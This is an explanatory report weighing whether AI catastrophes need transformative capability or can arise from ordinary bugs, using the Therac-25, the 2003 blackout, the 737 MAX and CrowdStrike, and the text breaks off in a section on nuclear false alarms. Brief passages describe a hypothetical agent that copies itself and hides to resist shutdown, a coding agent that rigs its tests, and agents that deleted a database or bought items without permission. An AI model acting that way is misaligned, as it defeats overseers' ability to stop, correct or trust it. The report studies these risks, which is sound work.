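# Do catastrophic AI failures require transformative capability, or can ordinary bugs suffice?

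## What is being asked, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail often, mostly without much harm. Some researchers think a failure could one day kill millions of people or end humanity's control over its own future, but they disagree about what that would take. One view is that AI becomes catastrophically dangerous only when it is capable enough to pursue goals its makers did not intend and to keep people from stopping it. The other is that an ordinary bug is enough if the faulty system runs something many people depend on. Which view is right affects where money and attention should go, because backup equipment and manual controls protect well against a bug but much less well against a system that can plan around them.

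A simple program might balance a regional power grid by comparing electricity demand with supply every few seconds and adjusting the output of power stations. If a programmer had typed a plus instead of a minus, the program could, under a rare combination of readings, raise output when the grid needs less power. Safety equipment would then disconnect the generators, and the region would lose power.

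In another hypothetical case, an agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself, outperforms skilled people at programming, persuasion and planning. During training it acquired an aim its developers did not want. It cannot achieve that aim once it is turned off, so it copies itself to other machines and hides its activity from the people who might shut it down. Behaviour that hinders people from stopping a system is called shutdown resistance.

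Either system might do terrible damage, but in different ways. The grid program does harm through the hospitals, water pumps, traffic signals and telephone masts connected to it. It stops contributing to the disaster when engineers take it offline and run the grid by hand, although the consequences may last for weeks. The agent itself selects the harmful actions and, unlike a bug, can change them when people respond.

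### The basic terms

The two systems differ in several ways at once, and the argument is easier to follow with a separate word for each.

*Capability* is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it is permitted to do it. A model that can write working malware has that capability even if its operator blocks every request for it. *Transformative capability* is ability great enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A plausible example is a system that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence this way.

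An *ordinary fault*, or bug, is an error in code, data, settings or design that makes a system misbehave without serving any goal of the system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of Mariner 1, an $80 million spacecraft bound for Venus that was lost because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. A *misaligned goal* is an aim that a system consistently pursues and that differs from what its makers or users intended, as when a coding agent rigs its tests, task after task, to get a high score. The two can be hard to separate. Grey and Segerie also describe how OpenAI accidentally flipped a sign while training its language model GPT-2 and produced a model that wrote fluent text that was as offensive as it could make it.

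*Exposure* is what a system is connected to and allowed to do, and so how much harm its errors can cause. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army has little exposure, while the same system inside a weapons-targeting network has a great deal. This example comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who split the idea into three parts: the setting and purpose of a deployment, the resources a system can reach (such as an email account), and the actions its operators authorise.

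### Two questions that people run together

Is high capability necessary for catastrophe? Does most of the risk come from ordinary faults or from misaligned goals? Answering one of these questions does not settle the other, although people often treat them as a single question.

The claim that transformative capability is necessary means that no catastrophe can happen without it. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and the grid program is the obvious candidate. If a program that only compares two numbers can cause a catastrophe, then transformative capability is not necessary, however rare such cases are.

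Hardly anything in this debate is *sufficient* in the strict sense of being enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. A coding error that would be dangerous in a real power grid hurts nobody in a classroom simulation of one. Even a very capable agent has no way to use its abilities on the outside world if it runs on a computer with no network connection and no human contact. When people say that "an ordinary bug can suffice", they mean that a bug with enough exposure can cause a catastrophe without great capability.

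The *main source* of risk is the one that accounts for the largest share of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems like the grid program have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century and systems like the agent have a 10 per cent chance. Transformative capability would then not be necessary for a catastrophe, but misaligned goals would still account for most of the risk. Proving that a bug could cause a catastrophe therefore doesn't show that bugs deserve most of the attention. The grid could still be unsafe even if capable agents are the larger danger.

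A highly capable system can also have an ordinary fault, a combination that neither of the two opening systems illustrates. In the account of Stix and colleagues, people lose control of AI when a malfunction occurs in a world that is already vulnerable, meaning one where a sufficiently capable system has, or could get, the access it needs to do great harm. The malfunction is necessary but not sufficient. It can be a misaligned goal or what they call a "pure malfunction", which is close to an ordinary fault. Even if researchers solved the problem of misaligned goals, they argue, pure malfunctions would still occur now and then, since nobody can prove in advance that a complex system has none. Their argument is theoretical and includes no probabilities, but it shows that one can think capability is necessary for the worst outcomes without thinking that the system must also have a bad goal.

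### Three scales of harm

Whether the grid program is a counterexample depends on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. A blackout that kills sixty people is a catastrophe by some legal and official standards, but nobody thinks it threatens human survival. Three thresholds separate these cases.

The lowest is a *large disaster*, an event that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The figures come from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California enacted in September 2025. The statute's threshold for a catastrophic risk, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shortened this to 50 deaths or $1 billion in its summary. The shorter version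 is easier to use because counts of serious injuries are hard to compare across accidents.

This report takes only the numbers from SB 53's definition. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that roughly five to eight companies had such models. The law also counts only a few kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or evading the developer's control. The faulty grid program could black out all of California without meeting the law's definition.

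The middle threshold, a *mass catastrophe*, is an event that causes more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. These figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they mark the top level of a five-level scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some of the risks on their list were already costing more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, because a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Their top level also includes harms that are hard to quantify, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, which the narrower definition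 here leaves out.

The threshold for a mass catastrophe is 20,000 times the threshold for a large disaster in deaths, but only 100 times in damage. One death is therefore equivalent to $20 million in damage at the lower threshold and $100,000 at the higher one. A software failure that stopped payments across a continent for a week might pass $100 billion in damage and count as a mass catastrophe without killing many people. The claim that a bug could cause a mass catastrophe is thus much easier to defend for damage than for deaths, and it should specify which measure it uses.

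Other writers set different thresholds. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population and from which recovery is possible. Saeri and colleagues contrast their threshold with the 800 million deaths required in an earlier forecasting tournament, which, not surprisingly, produced much lower probabilities. People who give different probabilities for an "AI catastrophe" may only be using different definitions.

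An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Its defining feature is permanence more than size. A disaster that killed two billion people would be a mass catastrophe rather than an existential one if the survivors could rebuild and govern themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and perhaps prosper but no longer have any real say over where civilisation goes. Irreversible collapse fits the definition used here to the extent that the survivors have permanently lost the means to shape their future.

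Each endpoint needs its own argument. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone arguing for extinction has to explain what happens to the people the initial disaster misses. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence of severe disruption, even worldwide, does not explain this. Anyone who claims that the grid program could end humanity therefore has a lot to prove. The agent case requires less proof, but it still requires some, because resisting shutdown for a month does not show that a system can resist it forever.

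### Degrees of lost control

A second kind of scale measures how far people have lost control of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It lists this under "malfunctions", along with everyday reliability problems such as fabricated information and flawed code, so the two opening systems would both fall under that heading. Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the outcomes could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

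Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at enormous cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the main case. Bounded loss of control begins at about $1.4 billion in damage, which is an old US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. That is close to SB 53's figure, so the category starts roughly where large disasters do and extends through mass catastrophes.

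They arrived at these categories by reading 130 works on advanced AI. Forty scenarios in those works met some definition of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict. None fell below the $1.4 billion line, which is why they left deviations out of "loss of control". Other authors imagined these scenarios, so the scenarios are evidence of what researchers worry about, not of what is likely.

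The most useful idea in this scale is persistence, the difficulty of interrupting a harmful process once it has started. A faulty grid program can score high on severity and low on persistence because it can cause a terrible blackout but is easy to shut off. An agent that resists shutdown is dangerous largely because it scores high on both. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage to measure severity and persistence in their 12 scenarios, so none of them can show one high and the other low.

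### Who holds which view

Engineers who work on the safety of aircraft, reactors and power networks tend to think ordinary faults can cause a catastrophe, because so many of the accidents they study began that way. Critics of AI hype often agree, and see talk of superhuman machines as a distraction from the weaker software that already makes important decisions badly. Researchers who study advanced AI more often expect the worst harm to come from capable systems with misaligned goals.

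Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in early 2025, found a related divide between one cluster of respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, and another who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent. The two clusters differed sharply over the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap between them and the other groups is uncertain. The survey had no questions about bugs, so it doesn't show whether people who see AI as a tool worry about a badly made one.

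The camps also overlap. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing experts' arguments, finds little disagreement about which outcomes would be good. It traces the dispute over existential risk to differing predictions, above all about whether advanced AI will stay controllable, which means evidence can bear on the dispute.

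Some of the more careful positions draw on both sides. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. In their view, a system with narrow abilities can matter a great deal if it runs something critical, or if many institutions rely on copies that share the same error. They add that this does not show that a moderately capable system could cause an existential catastrophe.

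## How much harm have ordinary software faults done?

Faults in ordinary software have killed hundreds of people and left tens of millions without electricity. Investigators have examined four such failures in unusual detail: those of a radiation machine in the 1980s, a power company's alarm system in 2003, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software in 2018 and 2019, and a security update in 2024. None of these programs had meaningful intelligence, goals of its own, or a design meant to resist being switched off. People were still slow to stop some of them, taking 20 months in one case.

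### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals had eleven of the machines, which gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and government files, links three deaths to the overdoses. A fourth patient died of cancer, and the other two had lasting injuries.

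The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment, and the great danger was that the strong beam would come on with the turntable in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this whatever the software did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

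In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the remaining fields, all within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a coding error made the program check for corrections only at the start of that period. The turntable therefore moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

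The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose reading that was far too low. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she always did, and the machine fired again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months after the accident.

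A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program ran its set-up routine repeatedly while the machine was being readied, adding one to a counter on each pass. It skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press the "set" button just as it did. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

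AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. One person had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. The error behind the Tyler accidents was also present in the Therac-20, but hardware protection limited its effects to blown fuses, so nobody had looked for it. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before anything went seriously wrong.

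Anyone could have stopped a Therac-25 by cutting its power, but the machines kept running because the people responsible for them did not believe they were dangerous. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch that it could not show had failed, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 it told the Yakima clinic that the machine could not have caused an earlier injury the clinic had reported. The fault was identified only after a second patient in Tyler received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and practised the operator's keystrokes with her until he could produce the fault at will.

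AECL's first remedy was to have hospitals remove the up-arrow key and tape over the switch beneath it. In February 1987, after the last overdose and 20 months after the first accident, US and Canadian regulators had the company tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. AECL then added hardware that could shut off the beam and check the turntable independently of the software. A bug cannot resist shutdown, but it can keep causing harm for a long time if nobody recognises the harm.

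### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran its network using a computer system that sounded an alarm whenever a line failed or approached its limits. Shortly after 2.14 pm the alarms stopped working, and nothing in the system alerted the operators to the failure.

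The fault was a *race condition*, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in the wrong order. Two parts of the alarm program wrote to the same data at once and corrupted it, which sent the program into an endless loop. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) quotes a manager at the manufacturer, GE Energy, as saying that the system had previously run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing. The bug could occur only within a window of milliseconds. Engineers took about eight weeks to find it, and succeeded only by deliberately slowing the system down while feeding it alarms.

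Unprocessed data piled up behind the stalled alarm program, and at 2.41 pm the server running it failed. A backup server automatically took over, but theалarm program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 3.08 pm and thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still not working, and the staff did not check with the control room.

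Meanwhile, between 3.05 and 3.42 pm, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, although each was carrying less power than its rated limit. Their load shifted to other lines and overloaded some of them. Neighbouring utilities and grid coordinators telephoned to ask about the failures, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because their own screens looked normal. Just before 4.06 pm another major line failed, and within about six minutes much of the north-eastern grid had broken into isolated pieces. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States alone $4 billion to $10 billion.

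The bug's share of the blame for the blackout is debatable. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid's reliability council, NERC, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". This view has considerable merit, because FirstEnergy had let the trees grow, and the Task Force found that it could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. But operators have no reason to cut off a city if they don't know their network is failing, and the failed alarms deprived FirstEnergy's operators of an hour's warning between the loss of the first big line and the collapse.

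The blackout therefore fits the weaker sense in which a bug can "suffice". The fault caused damage only in combination with tall trees, poor training and a heavily connected grid, but it did not require a capable machine. GE Energy later sent a patch to more than 100 utilities that used the same system and could have had the same silent failure.

### The 737 MAX and the difference between reliable and safe

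Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the aircraft less stable in some extreme situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so if that sensor was wrong, it would push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally, and do so again after the pilots pulled up.

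Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board. Aviation authorities then grounded the aircraft model. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars.

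MCAS lowered the nose when it received a reading that the nose was too high, as its designers intended, so a coding error such as a misplaced minus sign isn't needed to explain what it did. The problem was their assumption that the reading would be right, or that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem if it was wrong. Boeing had also removed references to MCAS from the material it gave pilots, so the crew of the first aircraft had to fight a system they had not been told about.

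A year before the first crash, Nancy Leveson, the engineer who had co-written the Therac-25 investigation, argued in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers keep confusing reliability with safety. Reliability is how consistently software does what its specification requires, while safety is whether the whole system avoids harming anyone in the setting where people use it. She also argued that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. If the specification is wrong, testing the program against it will not reveal the problem, and making the program more reliable will only make it do the wrong thing more consistently.

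The same coding error was harmless in the Therac-20 and lethal in the Therac-25 because the surrounding hardware was different, so nobody could have told from the code alone which machine was safe.

The 737 MAX is an imperfect example. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also concludes that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so at least some of the requirements were better than the system Boeing built. The committee's staff blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and very weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. AirInsight's (2020) summary of the findings notes that Boeing dismissed or poorly addressed internal safety concerns about MCAS.

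Official checks had the same weakness that Leveson described in software testing. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

"Bug" here covers design errors as well as coding errors. Counting only coding errors would exclude the 737 MAX, by far the deadliest case, and leave only the Therac-25's three deaths. The wider definition seems right for this debate, because a design error requires no more intelligence in the machine than a coding error does.

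### The CrowdStrike update

The faulty software on the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could hurt only the patient being treated. But on 19 July 2024, a mistake by the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers around the world (Vumetric, *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*, 2024).

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it new attack patterns in files that count as settings, not program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a miscount. For one new type of pattern, introduced in February 2024, a definition file listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This caused no crashes for five months because every such pattern had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the program did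 not check the missing value.

The July update included the first pattern that needed a 21st value. The program tried to read that value from a list of 20 and so read memory past the end of the list. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error like this can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern both manually and automatically, but all 12 automated test cases used the same wildcard. The program that checked each update before release relied on the definition file, so it also expected 21 inputs. The first few updates of this type had caused no trouble, which made the next one look safe. The company also did not release these files in stages. Sending the new file to a small group of customers first would very probably have exposed the fault, because computers crashed as soon as they had to use it.

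CrowdStrike's own distribution system spread the fault faster than anyone could react, and no computer passed it to another. The damage was limited because computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's usual Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases, a check that stops the program reading past the end of the list, and controls that let customers decide when to accept an update.

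Falcon contains AI models, but CrowdStrike describes the patterns in these files as separate from those models. The faulty part of Falcon compared text with a list.

The event affected 8.5 million computers, so the damage would reach $1 billion if the average loss per computer were about $118. That is a small loss for a machine that a business depends on, so the event very likely counts as a large disaster. For the damage to reach $100 billion and count as a mass catastrophe, the average loss would have to be nearly $12,000, which is hard to believe across so many machines.

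### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI now contributes to such accidents. Microsoft's email and messaging services went down worldwide for nearly 24 hours on Thursday 12 November. The FAA stopped flights across the United States the next day, and JPMorgan Chase's banking systems were down for hours on Monday 16 November. An internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, also failed that week.

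*Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes explanations from Microsoft, Chase and the FAA, none of which blamed AI. Microsoft blamed an undetected bug introduced in July, combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. Chase blamed a software bug, which an FBI official linked to a release the bank had put out that same Monday. The FAA described a flood of data that destabilised old equipment and disrupted radar and communications at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. According to *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the government said the trigger was the replacement of old copper wires with fibre. The FAA was still investigating the root cause.

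The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said in a television interview that he believed "super intelligence" was responsible for the incidents, citing a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact theorized that programs able to write and repair code were overwhelming systems that couldn't keep up. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, and called the incidents unrelated.

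The evidence for an indirect link is better. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in existing software, and companies are rushing to repair the flaws before attackers use them. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, botched repairs of this kind were connected to the NSA outage and the banking outages. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress the same explanation. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws that one AI model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

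This is compatible with what Chase said, since a bug in a new release can also be a badly tested security repair. It doesn't obviously cover Microsoft's bug or the FAA's cables. By the government's account, which VandeHei and Allen relate, flights stopped because a wiring job went wrong, yet they say the whole cluster is most likely the first wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, went further, writing that America's infrastructure was "melting" and that AI appeared to be partly responsible. He treated Mullin's interview as an official admission. He told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid and that he had the same intuition as Mullin's contact. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing causes, and Marcus suggested that outside researchers might test his view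 using public logs. For now, his view rests on distrust and intuition, while the patching account is supported by at least some testimony.

If the patching account is right, the failures were still ordinary faults, caused by people installing changes that broke conventional systems. A highly capable AI system contributed by finding so many flaws that staff had to make changes faster than they could test them. Greater capability can therefore make ordinary faults more frequent even if no AI system has a misaligned goal. Steinhauer defends this rapid patching on the grounds that leaving the flaws in place would be worse, just as letting a cracked bridge fall is worse than closing it.

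### Where the cases fall on the scale of harm

The table below applies the three thresholds set out earlier. The November outages count separately, since officials described them as unrelated.

| Case | Main harm | Large disaster? | Mass catastrophe? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | Six overdoses, three resulting deaths | No | No | No |
| North American blackout, 2003 | 50 million people without power; $4–10 billion in US costs | Yes, by damage | No | No |
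| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | 346 deaths in two crashes; billions of dollars in losses | Yes, by deaths and damage | No | No |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | More than 8.5 million computers crashed | Very likely, by damage | Almost certainly not | No |
| Outages of November 2026 | Flights stopped nationwide; email and banking down for hours | Uncertain | No sign of it | No |

Ordinary faults have caused large disasters, so transformative capability is not necessary at that scale. None of these cases was a mass catastrophe. Their death tolls fell far short of the threshold, and the 737 MAX crashes would have had to kill about 2,900 times as many people to reach it. The damage came much closer, with the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout at a tenth of the damage threshold. None of the cases threatened humanity's survival or its control over its future.

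The absence of a worse disaster so far is good evidence against frequent catastrophes from bugs but weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose software has run critical infrastructure for 50 years, with a constant 6 per cent chance each year of a mass catastrophe from an ordinary fault. The chance of getting through all 50 years without one would still be almost 5 per cent. At the same rate, the chance of getting through the next century without one would be about 0.2 per cent. The record is therefore just about compatible with a very serious risk, as well as with a negligible one.

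A long run without accidents is more informative when it can be compared with a known accident rate. Leveson gives the example of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. Before then, the Navy had lost a submarine about every three years. In the following 54 years, it lost no submarines in the programme. At the old rate, it would have lost 18. No one has a comparable earlier rate for mass catastrophes caused by software.

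The people who ran the failed systems could point to clean records. GE Energy's software had run for three million hours, the Tyler clinic had treated 500 patients, and CrowdStrike had released earlier updates without trouble. Leveson, after 30 years of investigating software accidents and reading reports on them, wrote that in every case someone had used a calculated probability to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen.

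The record also has gaps. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, learned of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. They called the Therac-25 accidents the most serious involving computers up to that time, but only among those that were "nonmilitary and admitted". A count of deaths also leaves out near misses, such as false alarms of nuclear attack, however close they came to disaster. No record kept by living people could include human extinction, so its absence is not evidence that the risk was small.

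The most important limitation of this history is that most of it comes from a time when one mistake could not spread nearly as far as it can now. The Therac-25's faults could reach eleven machines in 1985, while CrowdStrike's reached millions in one day in 2024. The history therefore can't show what the same kind of mistake would do in systems that are larger, more alike and more closely connected.

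## Could an ordinary fault spread until it killed millions?

No single aircraft or radiation machine can kill a million people or do $100 billion in damage. To cause a mass catastrophe, a fault would have to spread. It could set off a chain of failures, as happened on the power grid in 2003, or it could sit in a component that thousands of organisations share, as the CrowdStrike fault did in 2024.

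### Are large accidents inevitable?

The best-known theory of how small faults grow comes from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, who began work on it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot follow at the time. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads from one part to the next before anyone can act.

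A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Several trivial faults can combine, and the operators have minutes to work out what is happening from instruments that may be wrong.

Perrow also distrusted the usual remedy of adding more safety devices. These make a system more complex, encourage staff to assume that something else will catch their mistakes, and tempt managers to run the system faster. (CrowdStrike's program was itself a safety device.) He advised radically redesigning the most dangerous systems or, where that was impossible, giving them up.

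Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the main reply to Perrow. They studied US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which should have had frequent disasters if Perrow was right, but did not. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. Staff there report small errors promptly and treat them as symptoms of a larger problem. They check one another's work, and in an emergency they let the person who best understands the problem take charge, regardless of rank. Roberts proposed that an organisation counted as highly reliable if it could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times but did not.

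Both sides accept that complex, tightly coupled systems can produce accidents that nobody foresees. They disagree about whether good management can keep preventing them. The Berkeley research makes a strong case that good practice prevents many accidents. The 2003 blackout also supports this, because FirstEnergy's operators dismissed telephone calls that a high-reliability organisation would have taken seriously. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, which can also result from luck. Carrier crews also get constant practice at landing aircraft, whereas nobody gets to practise restoring power to a whole continent.

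Neither theory predicts how large an accident will be. Perrow treated the potential for catastrophe as a separate condition, and the accident that inspired his theory killed nobody. Two simple models are more useful for thinking about size.

### When one failure causes others

If each failure in a network causes, on average, R further failures, then one initial failure leads to an expected R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. The expected total, including the initial failure, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.5 the expected total is 2, and at R = 0.99 it is 100.

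The total number of failures rises slowly at first as R increases, then very steeply. Raising R from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 of a failure, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50. A network can therefore lose most of its spare capacity without seeming much less safe, then become dangerous after losing a little more.

Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, then at R = 0.99 about 37 per cent of cascades stop at the initial failure. The standard deviation is nearly 1,000, ten times the average. Most cascades are tiny and a few enormous ones account for most of the damage, so it is hard to predict the size of the largest from a long list of small incidents.

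Above R = 1, the formula no longer applies, because each round is on average larger than the one before. Many faults still die out by chance, but at R = 1.1 about 18 per cent of faults keep growing until someone stops them or nothing is left to break.

In real networks, R varies. On a power grid, it rises as the surviving lines take on the load of the failed ones, which is why the 2003 blackout built up slowly and then spread within minutes. It falls when engineers split the network into separate sections, keep capacity in reserve or repair parts faster than they break. The death toll also depends on how many people each failure kills. If each killed ten, a cascade would need 100,000 failures to kill a million people.

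### When everyone depends on the same part

A fault does not have to spread between organisations if they all have it already. Engineers call failures that result from a shared fault *common-cause failures*. If 1,000 operators, such as water companies, each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any given year, an average of one fails each year.

If the failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 1 in 10^3000. Even ten failures in one year would happen only about once in nine million years.

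Now suppose that all 1,000 operators use the same control program and that every failure comes from a fault in it. The average is still one failure a year, but now all 1,000 operators fail together about once in a thousand years. The harm from a simultaneous failure may be far more than 1,000 times the harm from a single one. A town whose water supply fails can bring in tankers from neighbouring towns, but not if their supplies have failed too.

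The shared program would also look safer. Over 50 years, a regulator would see about 50 separate failures among the independent operators. With the shared program, there would be a 95 per cent chance of seeing none. The regulator might well conclude that everyone should switch to it.

Most real cases lie in between. If the shared program accounted for a tenth of each operator's risk, all 1,000 would fail together about once in 10,000 years, still far more often than if their faults were independent. This result doesn't depend on how capable the program is. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that institutions relying on the same AI models or decision systems may fail together.

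### False alarms of nuclear attack

Neither model includes an explosive. The most direct way a small fault could kill a million people is through weapons that already exist. On at least three occasions, warning systems have falsely indicated a nuclear attack, and people had to catch the error.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The same information appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

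The apparent attack was a simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. It says that software for testing NORAD's computers somehow got into the live warning display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers cancelled the alert because radars and satellites showed no sign of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for staff to be sceptical from the start.

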